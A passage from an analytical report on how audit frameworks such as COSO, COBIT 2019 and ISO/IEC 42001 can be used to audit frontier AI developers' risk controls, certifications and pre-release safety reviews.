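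The test of operation concerned emergency changes. The company required every emergency change to go through the normal process afterwards, including discussion by a change management board. The auditor traced 25 emergency changes from the company's change management tool. Three had never gone back into the normal process, and only 10 of the other 22 had any record of a discussion at the board. The guide rates the control ineffective on both counts.

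Three failures in 25 changes give a sample failure rate of 12%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 28%. The auditor could also show that only 10 of the 25 changes had gone through the entire procedure. The company's actual performance may be worse than these figures suggest, because the sample came from the tool and would miss any change an engineer made without logging it. At a frontier developer, the auditor should therefore also compare the tool's records with the record of what ran on the servers.

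In the third step, the auditor asked how much the failures mattered. The change manager said that the three missing changes affected non-critical systems, and other board members confirmed this. They also said that the board had discussed the other 12 but failed to write it down. The guide keeps both findings but rates them as less important than they first seemed.

Asking about impact is sensible, since a missed review matters more for a weapons filter than for a trivial system. But the evidence in the example is rather weak. The people who ran the control also lowered the rating, and under the PCAOB's standard, inquiry alone is never enough to show that a control works. The auditor could have checked a list of systems to see whether the three systems were critical, but no document could show whether 12 undocumented discussions took place. For a safeguard against serious misuse, it would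 be safer to treat an undocumented review as not having happened.

An entry in COBIT 2019 contains practices, activities and metrics, but no audit test steps. ISACA now publishes those in separate audit programmes, which members can often download free. ISACA's shop lists programmes for change management, IT risk management and information security management, among others. Its COBIT page also lists one for DevOps, a way of working in which the same teams build and run software, and a volume of IT control objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley. ISACA's IT Audit Framework sets the standards for auditors. ISACA says the fifth edition, from February 2026, adds guidance on auditing AI and machine learning.

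### MEA02 and MEA04: checking the checks

Two of COBIT's 40 objectives are about control and audit. Their predecessors in 2000 were processes for assessing whether internal control was adequate, obtaining independent assurance and providing for independent audit.

MEA02, Managed System of Internal Control, is mainly for management. Under it, the company monitors its controls, reviews whether those in its business processes work, has teams assess their own controls, and identifies and reports deficiencies. For the Friday repair, the safeguards team might go through its emergency changes every month and tell the chief risk officer about any that nobody reviewed. COSO's monitoring principles are much the same but more general.

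MEA04, Managed Assurance, covers independent checks. It is one of the processes ISACA added when it expanded the framework from 37 processes in COBIT 5 to 40 in COBIT 2019. Under MEA04, the company makes sure its assurance providers are independent and qualified, plans their work according to risk, and sets the objectives, scope and work programme of each audit. COBIT has separate practices for testing the design of controls and for testing their operation. The auditors also report their findings and follow up on them.

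The two objectives fit the three lines model well. Teams and risk managers can do most of the work under MEA02, while MEA04 comes close to describing the job of the internal audit team that Schuett proposed for frontier developers. But MEA04 requires auditors who are both independent and qualified, and they will be hard to find. Many of the people who can judge a test of a model's biological knowledge work for the developers, and someone who moves from the evaluation team to internal audit should not audit the previous year's evaluations, because they would be checking their own work.

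MEA02 without MEA04 would leave the board with only the teams' assessments of their own work. If the organization relied on MEA04 alone, problems that the engineers could have found in a week would go unnoticed until the annual audit.

### What ISACA has added for AI

ISACA's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early attempt to apply COBIT 2019 to AI. It starts with strategic risks, such as IT plans that do not match business needs, and then works through one practice, DSS06.05, in detail. Under this practice, a company should trace business information back to the event that produced it and to the people accountable for it. Keeping the record of transactions is a level 2 activity, and deciding how long to keep it is level 3. One metric is the number of incidents in which the company cannot recover a transaction's history.

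The paper suggests using DSS06.05 to make sure that audit trails explain the reasoning behind every decision an AI system makes. This goes well beyond the practice itself, because a complete log can record the system's inputs and outputs without showing why it made a decision. The paper's test question is whether the AI's decision seems appropriate given its inputs and use, and two auditors could reach opposite answers.

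It generally advises IT auditors to "focus on controls and governance, not algorithms" and to leave the algorithms to specialists. This division of labour can work at a frontier developer, as long as someone hires the specialists. An IT auditor can establish that the right version of a model went through the required tests, but can't judge whether those tests were any good.

ISACA returned to the subject in 2025 with a white paper, *Leveraging COBIT for Effective AI System Governance*. ISACA's announcement lists six benefits of using COBIT for AI, including clear ownership of each project, risk assessment throughout a system's life, and better use of data and staff. The most detailed assessment of the paper comes from two ISACA members, 小宮 and 高橋 (2025), who review it in *AI ガバナンスに関する情報提供* ("Information on AI governance") for the standards committee of ISACA's Tokyo chapter.

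According to their review, the first half of the white paper surveys the risks of AI and the main guidelines and laws. It sorts the risks into five groups: ethical use, policy and governance, technology and infrastructure, operations and organisation, and emerging and strategic risks. Each group includes specific scenarios, which the reviewers found useful in practice. The second half applies COBIT's five domains to the life of an AI system, using the example of an online shop that introduces AI customer service and has to deal with bias, regulation and maintaining the system's performance.

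The Tokyo reviewers' main criticism is that parts of the paper feel abstract as guidance on AI, because COBIT's structure is meant to fit all kinds of information technology. They wanted more concrete goals and examples for designing, developing, introducing, running and monitoring a system. The objection is fair, but it is weaker for the online shop than for a frontier developer, because buying a chatbot is much like buying any other software. The shop's case offers little that a company could copy when deciding whether its new model is too dangerous to release.

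ISACA's Artificial Intelligence Audit Toolkit is much more specific. It lists controls for AI systems and gives questions, an assessment method and the evidence to ask for with each one. Product teams can use the evidence lists to improve their processes, risk managers can use the toolkit to write policies, and internal auditors can use the assessment methods to test whether the controls work. The toolkit also maps its controls to the EU's AI Act and to the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute.

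Although ISACA publishes both, the toolkit seems to owe little to COBIT. ISACA's product page says only that the controls come from "select control frameworks and law". A fuller description by ISACA names the sources:

- NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security and privacy controls, and ISO 27001, the international standard for information security.
- The EU's AI Act and Singapore's model framework for AI governance.
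- MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of methods for attacking AI systems, and a list of the top ten security risks in machine learning from OWASP, a software security group.
- The UK Information Commissioner's Office, whose work on explaining AI decisions supplies the aims for the controls, including fairness, responsibility, and safety and performance.

COBIT is not on that list, so an auditor who takes a control from the toolkit should not call it a COBIT objective, and should look up the original source before relying on it. Because so many of the sources are about security, the toolkit is likely to help more with protecting an AI system from attackers than with deciding whether the system should exist in its present form.

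小林 and colleagues, who reviewed the toolkit for the same Tokyo committee, report three practical problems. The toolkit has so many items that choosing the relevant ones takes considerable time, and some questions are abstract. It also assumes that a company develops and manages the entire AI system itself, which makes it awkward for the many companies that only connect to someone else's model. This assumption is an advantage for a frontier developer, because it does build the whole system and most other guidance, including COSO's on generative AI, is written for customers.

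The toolkit also has no pass or fail criteria, so each organisation has to define its own. In an audit of a frontier developer, the auditor should agree those criteria with the board before testing starts. If the product team sets them after seeing the results, it can choose ones that guarantee a pass, however demanding the questions are.

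## What does ISO/IEC 42001 ask for, and what does a certificate show?

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Unlike COSO's framework and COBIT, it is entirely about AI, and a company can hire an outside body to certify that the company conforms to it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged as a national standard.

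ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. A management system is the set of policies, objectives, roles and processes through which an organisation runs some part of its work. The best-known standards of this kind are ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 shares their clause numbers and much of their wording. All three set requirements for how an organisation works, not for its products. For example, an ISO 9001 certificate shows that a brake factory has an orderly system for managing quality, but does not certify the brakes.

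### Clauses 4 to 10 and the annexes

Every conforming company must meet the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. Under clause 4, the company works out what affects its AI work, who has a stake in that work, and which parts of the business the management system will cover. Clause 5 requires top management to lead and to issue an AI policy. Clause 6 covers planning, which includes finding risks and choosing controls. Clause 7 covers resources, competence and records. The company carries out its plans under clause 8, measures and audits the results under clause 9, and corrects what went wrong under clause 10.

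The scope a company chooses under clause 4 can determine how useful the other requirements are. A company may limit the management system to one division, and "top management" then means the people who run that division. A developer could include the unit that sells its chatbot and leave out the laboratory that trains the model.

Annex A lists controls, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. A company does not have to use every control in Annex A or justify departing from the guidance in Annex B, even though ISO labels both annexes "normative", which usually marks a binding part of a standard. Annex C, which is only informative, suggests 11 objectives, among them safety, fairness and privacy. It also suggests seven sources of risk, which include poor training data and faulty hardware but not a model's ability to help an attacker.

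### The 38 controls in Annex A

Annex A has nine groups of controls, numbered A.2 to A.10. It has ten objectives because group A.6 has two parts, each with its own objective.

| Group | Objective, in short | Controls | One of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | Give direction and support for AI according to business requirements | 3 | Document a policy on developing or using AI |
| A.3 Internal organisation | Establish accountability for a responsible approach | 2 | Define and allocate roles |
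| A.4 Resources | Account for the system's resources in order to understand its risks | 5 | Document the people involved and their skills |
| A.5 Impacts | Assess effects on individuals, groups and societies | 4 | Assess and document effects on society |
| A.6.1 Development guidance | Set objectives and processes for responsible development | 2 | Document objectives and build them into development |
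| A.6.2 Life cycle | Define criteria and requirements for each stage | 7 | Decide when to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use |
| A.7 Data | Understand the role and effects of data | 5 | Set requirements for data quality and ensure that data meet them |
| A.8 Information | Give those concerned what they need to assess the risks | 4 | Give users the necessary information |
| A.9 Use | Use AI responsibly and according to company policy | 3 | Ensure that people use the system as intended |
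| A.10 Third parties | Stay accountable when other companies are involved | 3 | Allocate responsibilities among partners, suppliers and customers |

Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the company to "document" something, such as a policy, a process or the source of its data. Most of the others require it to define, determine, establish or provide something. Only five directly require it to "ensure" a result, and the company still decides what counts as success. Under A.7.4, for example, the company's data must meet quality requirements that the company itself writes. As Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

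The objectives are this open because the same text has to work for a hospital that buys scheduling software and for a company that trains the software's underlying model. This makes them hard to use in an audit. For example, the objective of A.6.2 is to define criteria for each stage of a system's life, and a developer would have defined a criterion for release even if it required only that the model answer within two seconds.

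An auditor therefore needs more specific objectives than the ten in Annex A. The standard allows a company to add its own control objectives and take extra controls from existing sources. For example, a company could include COBIT's practice for emergency changes in its ISO management system as written.

### From a risk to a statement of applicability

A company chooses its controls under clause 6.1.3, and it starts from its risks, not from Annex A. Suppose a developer's new model is very good at finding flaws in software, and a customer could use it to break into other people's networks. The developer has already decided, under clause 6.1.1, which risks it accepts. Under clause 6.1.2 it has estimated how likely such a break-in is and what it would mean for the company, for individuals and for society. By its own criteria the risk is too high. Clause 6.1.3 then takes it through these steps:

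1. It chooses a treatment. The clause does not list the options, but the AI risk framework of NIST has four: mitigate the risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The developer decides to mitigate it by selling the model only to security firms that it has vetted.
2. It determines every control that this treatment needs. The developer settles on a vetting procedure, a log of each customer's use, and a weekly review of suspicious accounts.
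3. It compares these controls with Annex A to check that it has not left out a necessary one. The log corresponds to A.6.2.8. Control A.10.2, on allocating responsibilities, exposes an omission: a cloud company will also sell the model, and nobody has settled who vets its customers.
4. It adds whatever it needs beyond Annex A. The vetting and the weekly review have no direct counterpart there, so the developer designs them itself.
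5. It writes the statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the company has included and excluded.
6. It draws up a treatment plan. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

Part of the developer's statement of applicability might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Included | We need them to notice customers who attack networks |
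| Allocating responsibilities (A.10.2) | Included | A cloud company resells the model |
| Vetting of customers (our own) | Included | This is the main treatment for the risk |
| Intended use of the AI system (A.9.4) | Excluded | We make AI systems, and our customers use them |

An auditor should challenge the last row. If the developer's engineers run the model on their own code, the developer is also a user, and internal deployment needs its own controls. The statement is useful because it makes such decisions visible. COSO and COBIT also let a company set aside points that do not fit, but a missing control is easier to find when the company has to write down why it left it out.

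The statement must also cover every risk the company has identified and the controls for it. An auditor can check for risks without a control and for controls that no longer address any risk, but these checks won't find a risk the company never identified. A company may exclude a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it, so a careless assessment can justify a very short list of controls.

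Step 6 also has a weakness, because the standard doesn't specify who the "designated management" is. The head of product could therefore accept the remaining risk of a product launch. The standard defines "governing body", which includes boards of directors, but clauses 4 to 10 give that body no duties. COBIT is stronger here because it has the board decide how much risk to accept. An auditor who wants to hold the directors accountable for that decision should take the objective from COBIT.

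### Group A.5, from objective to guidance

ISO/IEC 42001 addresses harm to people outside the company in a group of controls, A.5, whose objective is to assess a system's impact on individuals, groups and societies throughout its life. None of COBIT's enterprise goals is about such harm.

The four controls in A.5 require the company to establish an assessment process (A.5.2), document the results and keep them for a defined period (A.5.3), assess the effects on individuals and groups (A.5.4), and assess the effects on society (A.5.5).

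Annex B gives more detail on these. The company's procedure should state when an assessment takes place, who performs it, and whether the result can trigger a review or an approval. The record can include the system's intended use, any reasonably foreseeable misuse, predictable failures and the means of human oversight. The guidance on effects on society mentions national security, public health, jobs and the environment, and advises companies to analyse how people could misuse a system. It also recommends consulting outside experts where necessary.

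For the flaw-finding model, an assessment along these lines would cover people other than the customers, such as the patients of a hospital whose network goes down. It would also cover what happens if a thief steals a security firm's login.

Clause 6.1.4 separately requires an impact assessment that covers foreseeable misuse, so a developer cannot avoid this work by excluding A.5 from its statement of applicability. Clause 8.4 requires the developer to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever a significant change is proposed. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the assessment as required for systems with a high potential impact. Clause 6.1.4 contains no such threshold, although the guidance lets a developer define the circumstances that call for an assessment.

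An auditor could write this control objective for the group: "Every model in use, inside or outside the company, has a current written assessment of how people could misuse it to harm others, with input from someone who knows that kind of attack." To test the design, the auditor reads the procedure and checks whether it defines a "significant change". To test operation, the auditor takes a list of models and versions from the company's servers and asks for an assessment dated before each change. The auditor can also test by reperformance, having an outside security specialist list the plausible misuses of one model without seeing the company's list, and then comparing the two.

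Even a careful assessment may change nothing, because the company only has to "consider" the results when it assesses its risks. A developer could record that its model might help someone shut down a hospital, judge this unlikely, have a manager accept the remaining risk, and still conform. "Foreseeable" is also vague, and a company with no security specialists will foresee less than one with twenty.

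### What the standard requires in the way of testing

Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The auditors must check whether the management system meets the standard and the company's own requirements, and whether the company has put it into effect and maintained it. The company defines the objectives, criteria and scope of each audit. It considers how important the processes are and what earlier audits found, and it chooses auditors who will be objective and impartial. An outside firm may do the audit on the company's behalf.

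The audit results go to "relevant managers", whereas Schuett wanted a frontier developer's internal auditors to report to the board. Top management sees trends in the results when it reviews the system under clause 9.3, but a finding that embarrasses top management might not reach the board.

Besides being audited, the company monitors whether its controls work (clause 8.1) and verifies that its risk treatment plan is effective (clause 8.3). When it finds a failure to meet a requirement, it corrects the failure, looks for the cause, checks whether similar failures exist elsewhere and reviews whether the correction worked (clause 10.2). These steps leave records, and last year's failures are a good place for an auditor to start.

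ISO defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation has carried out its planned activities and achieved its planned results. This covers both design and operation, but only relative to the organisation's own plan. If the developer planned to catch half of all suspicious accounts and did, its review was effective by this definition.

Annex B contains no audit test procedures. It describes what an impact assessment might contain, but not how many assessments an auditor should sample or how many poor ones to tolerate. The tests it suggests are tests of AI systems, such as deliberately feeding a system faulty data to see how its performance changes. To find out whether staff perform a control, the auditor needs a method from another source, such as the three steps in the *IT Assurance Guide* or the PCAOB's four kinds of test.

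### Who checks the certification bodies

The company being certified hires a certification body, which is supervised by a national accreditation body if the certification is accredited. BSI (2026), a British certification company, announced in March that it had American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in addition to British and Dutch accreditation. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year.

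Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for AI. These cover auditor competence, audit time and certification documents, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a secondary summary.

Anyone who relies on a certificate depends on the auditors' competence, the time they spent on site, and the certificate's description of its scope. An auditor who has only examined information security can confirm that an impact assessment exists, but may not notice that it leaves out the most likely attack. An auditor with too few days on site may miss the same omission. If the certificate describes its scope vaguely, a reader cannot tell which models the auditors looked at.

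### Which developers hold certificates

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all report certification, with different scopes.

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* has the widest description, covering the company's consumer and business products and its models, "in its role as an AI producer and AI provider". The description appears with a badge for ISO 42001 certification, but the page gives no date or certification body. StackPosture, an outside tracker of such credentials, recorded the certification on 10 June 2026 in *OpenAI* (2026).

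The standard distinguishes producers and providers from AI customers, a role that includes users. OpenAI's description does not mention the customer role, so it is unclear whether the certificate covers the company's own use of its models. Buyers also cannot look up which products are covered, because the July matrix in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has columns for security and privacy standards but none for ISO/IEC 42001.

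Google Cloud announced an accredited certificate earlier, in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024). The company now lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified, and refers readers to a public database for the certificate. The list does not mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Readers would have to check the certificate's exact scope to know whether it covers decisions made there.

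Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that its AI management system has achieved the standard. In a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials and offers the documents through its Trust Portal. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives 21 October 2025 as the date the company was listed, but the certificate may be older.

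Several other large companies have certificates for particular services or models:

- AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. Its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings.
- Microsoft's certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which include OpenAI models that Microsoft offers, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.
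- IBM obtained a certificate for its Granite models from the certification body Schellman. The process took under three months, and Schellman found no failures to conform.

The AWS and Google Cloud certificates of late 2024 predate the final version of ISO/IEC 42006. Microsoft's certificate covers how the company offers an OpenAI model to its customers, while OpenAI decides how that model is trained, so one model can fall under two certificates.

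### What an outsider can conclude

By itself, an accredited certificate shows that an outside auditor has examined the developer's AI management and found that it has a policy, criteria for acceptable risk, a process for assessing impacts, a statement of applicability and a programme of internal audits. An auditor will check again within about a year. This is useful to know about a young company that has grown quickly, and preparing for the audit may have forced its managers to settle who is responsible for what.

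An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not rate the model. CEPA, a think tank, points out that it cannot guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. EY CertifyPoint, a certification body, states a similar limit on an ISO 9001 certificate for Google, which gives no assurance about how well the company performs because auditors work from samples. ISO 9001 covers quality management, but audits under ISO/IEC 42001 also rely on samples.

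A certificate also doesn't show how cautious a company is. One developer might sell its flaw-finding model only to vetted security firms, while another publishes the weights of an equally capable model for anyone to download. If both assessed the risk, compared their controls with Annex A and had managers accept the remaining risk, they could both hold the same certificate. They would differ in their risk criteria and choice of risk treatment, which each company chooses for itself under the standard.

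"No findings" means that the auditors found no departure from the standard or from the company's own rules in what they examined. IBM's clean result in under three months may reflect good preparation, as IBM argues, or undemanding rules, and the result alone doesn't show which.

An outsider would learn much more from the statement of applicability, because it lists which controls the company left out and why. The standard requires a company to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a customer may have to ask for the statement. The customer should also ask for the exact scope of the certificate, the name of the accreditation body and the date of the last surveillance audit.

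### How the standard relates to NIST's framework and EU law

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance that describes good practice as a series of outcomes. A NIST crosswalk lists the related ISO/IEC 42001 clauses and guidance for each outcome. The two texts cover much of the same subject matter but often differ in how much they require.

Under one NIST outcome, Measure 2.6, a company demonstrates before deploying a system that it is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the company's tolerance. The crosswalk places four ISO items next to this outcome: repeated risk assessment, testing, monitoring and event logs. A company could do all four without demonstrating that its system is safe. Under another outcome, Measure 1.3, independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system take part in regular assessments. ISO requires internal auditors to be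 impartial but lets the company decide who assesses a system's impact. In both cases, an auditor can use NIST's stricter wording.

NIST based the crosswalk on the final draft of the standard, and the crosswalk contains some errors. For example, it once gives B.2.2, the guidance on AI policy, the title "Customers". It is safer to check any clause cited from the crosswalk against the published standard.

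Dhiman's August 2026 comparison adds the EU's AI Act. Dhiman sees the three texts as addressing different questions: how an organisation should govern AI, how it should manage AI risk, and what the law requires of it. Dhiman calls it a category error to present a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance with the Act. The Act applies to particular systems and the companies that supply or use them, whereas the certificate applies to a management system, so a bank could hold a certificate and still break the law with a single credit-scoring system.

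Under Article 40 of the Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law. Dhiman argues that certification and legal conformity remain separate until such standards are in place. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, for many of them until December 2027, partly because the standards were slow to arrive. Developers of general-purpose models, including frontier developers, have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 covers these models only through its general controls.

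Dhiman proposes one library of controls that serves all three texts, with a record of which requirement each control meets. A company would then not have to write the same risk assessment three times, but nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice. He also counts nine objectives in Annex A instead of ten, because he overlooks that A.6 is split into two.

Lawmakers could give a certificate legal weight. Colorado's original AI law recognised both ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. In Europe, Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafted a separate standard for that purpose, prEN 18286, and opened it for public comment in October 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 has changed little since 2023. AI Era reported in early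 2026 that no amendment had appeared and none was due that year, and Dhiman still described the standard as stable in August.

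## Which objectives fit a safety review before release?

In a safety review before release, some employees prepare the case for releasing a model, others criticise that case, and someone decides whether to release the model. COSO, COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 each have objectives for parts of this work. The objectives that fit depend on how the developer has divided the work and on what the law already requires.

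### Who prepares the case and who decides

Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier models in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic's original version defined the safeguards required at each level of capability, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

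In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic no longer promises to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some fixed commitments remain, such as filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. Otherwise, Anthropic explains in writing whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. An auditor can check that this explanation exists, covers the required topics and reached the right people, but has fewer fixed requirements to check it against than in 2023.

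The explanation appears in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and outside experts usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board's members. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if a major role in the decision is played by "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

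Anthropic does not time its Risk Reports to model launches. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so the analysis may appear well after staff start using the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that the company had an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month has a section on a review before internal deployment.

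Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must complete a full external review only if a report covers a model that could automate much of AI research and the report's public version leaves out information readers need to judge the conclusions. Since April, the Trust can also request one, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

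Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, show how little evidence such a reviewer may have. They belong to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and based their review solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change any conclusion. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. Their work is evidence about the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, but it can't show whether the company's staff carried out the safeguards that the report describes.

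OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, staff write one report on what a model can do and, if the model reaches the "High" level, another on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides and may reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. OpenAI publishes test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a major release.

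The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for a model that reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Staff write the case, and one of the company's governance bodies must find it adequate before general release. For some capabilities, the company also requires this before large-scale internal use. It publishes model cards and reports on its safety tests.

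At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who decide whether to release a model also run the business. An auditor should check that the safety review's advice reached them unaltered and that they recorded their reasons whenever they did not follow it.

### What the law adds at the moment of release

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed rules. A company that signs it defines in advance the level of risk it will accept and commits not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. Before putting a model on the European market, the company sends a report justifying its conclusion that the risk is acceptable to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. It must also involve independent outside evaluators, though the code allows exceptions.

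California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far third parties took part. Their frameworks must describe how they review those assessments and the adequacy of their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. New York's RAISE Act will have a similar requirement for the review before deployment.

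None of these texts specifies how safe a model has to be. According to GovAI, all three sets of rules build on the companies' own frameworks, so an auditor who looks to the law for a stricter criterion may find the industry's existing practice there.

The definitions also need attention, because SB 53 does not count giving a third party access to a model as deployment if the developer does so mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Even thousands of contractors rating a model's answers during training could fall under this exception.

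### Anthropic's gates of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with several decisions that an auditor could treat as gates. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

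The pause on general release still allows a limited release, for instance to vetted customers. An auditor would need to know which models count as new and advanced, what state the safeguards must reach before the pause ends, and who may end it. If a company leaves these points undefined, it can lift a pause at any time and still claim to have kept its commitment.

The 14-day wait is much easier to test, because the auditor only has to compare two dates. But someone has to define when the wait starts, and whether an engineer who uses the new model to fix a bug in the training software is doing capabilities research. The wait also needs a purpose that an auditor can check, because otherwise the company could comply without anyone examining the model during those 14 days. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a legal version.

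The training delay comes before there is a model to test. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the decision. Objectives for release do not cover this stage, so an auditor would need an objective that covers earlier stages.

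Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls these actions first steps and hopes to formalise them over time. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current. An auditor who took criteria only from that version would not have tested any of the three gates.

### Rating the catalogues task by task

In the ratings below, "as written" means an auditor could apply the entry to a frontier developer using ordinary professional judgement. "Once content is added" means the entry covers the right subject, but someone first has to fill in roles, criteria or definitions.

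| Task in the review | Entry | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set release criteria and approvals for each stage | ISO A.6.1.3 | Usable once content is added | The guidance lists criteria, sign-offs and change control, and the company writes all of them |
| Make sure a model meets the requirements before release | ISO A.6.2.5 | Usable once content is added | It covers the right moment but names no decider, evidence or uses |
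| Have independent people test the model | COBIT BAI07.05 | Unsuitable for dangerous abilities | The tests measure whether users get what they want |
| Put only the approved version into service | COBIT BAI07.06 | Usable as written if the developer hosts the model | Software releases pose the same problem |
| Decide how much risk to take | COBIT EDM03 | Usable once content is added | The board decides, but on risk to the company |
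| Oversee the review | COSO principle 2 | Usable as written | Independence from management means the same here as in finance |
| Give someone the authority to decide | COSO principle 3 | Usable once content is added | The company has to name the role and its powers |
| Hold the decider to account | COSO principle 5 | Usable as written | It already covers bonuses and excessive pressure |
| Assess again after a significant change | COSO principle 9 | Usable once content is added | It concerns changes that affect controls, and the company has to list the relevant changes to models |

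The two ISO controls cover different audit findings. Under A.6.1.3, a company defines and documents its development process, including, according to the Annex B guidance reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, "approvals and sign-offs necessary at various stages". This wording also covers the decision to start training. Under A.6.2.5, the company has to make sure that a model meets the requirements. An auditor who finds no written rule on who approves a launch should record that under A.6.1.3, while a launch that went ahead without the approval required by an existing rule belongs under A.6.2.5.

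Annex B also advises companies to consider whether they deploy components, such as the software and the model, separately. This advice is probably aimed at ordinary installation problems, but it is also useful for safety. A developer's filters are often separate programs from the model, so a company can deploy the model somewhere without switching the filters on.

COBIT's BAI07.06 covers the step after approval. The company puts the accepted version into service, may begin with a pilot, and goes back to the old version if serious problems appear. A release to a small group of vetted customers is a pilot in this sense. The practice does not work for published weights, because the company cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

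Under EDM03, the directors decide how much technology risk the company will take and approve the resulting tolerances. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge each Risk Report. An auditor applying EDM03 would look in the board minutes for the directors' discussion of the level of risk itself. The auditor also has to add an objective that covers harm to outsiders, for example from ISO's group A.5.

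Under COSO's principle 2, a board can hear about a release only after the executives have approved it and still oversee the control system, provided that it examines how well the reviews work and acts on what it finds. Anyone who wants the directors to decide before the launch has to write that rule separately. Anthropic's requirement for cases that depend on marginal risk could serve as a model.

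Principle 5 is more demanding. A company that follows it considers whether its targets and rewards put too much pressure on the people who operate controls. Anthropic made its stock market debut on 19 November after raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay. Its chief executive is one of the two people who approve Risk Reports and, as head of a newly listed company, is almost certainly under pressure to launch. The other approver is a better safeguard if their pay and career do not depend on the launch date, which an auditor can check in their employment contract and bonus plan.

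ISO/IEC 42001 has a stronger rule on changes than COSO. Clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes "are proposed or occur". The word "occur" covers unplanned changes, such as the discovery of a reliable way past a filter. COSO's principle 9 is more useful for changes in the organisation, such as half of the safety team leaving two months before a launch.

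### Why acceptance testing is the wrong model

BAI07.05 at first seems the most natural fit because its tests take place just before a system goes live. A group independent of the developers designs and runs them, someone logs the errors, and the business process owners sign off on the results.

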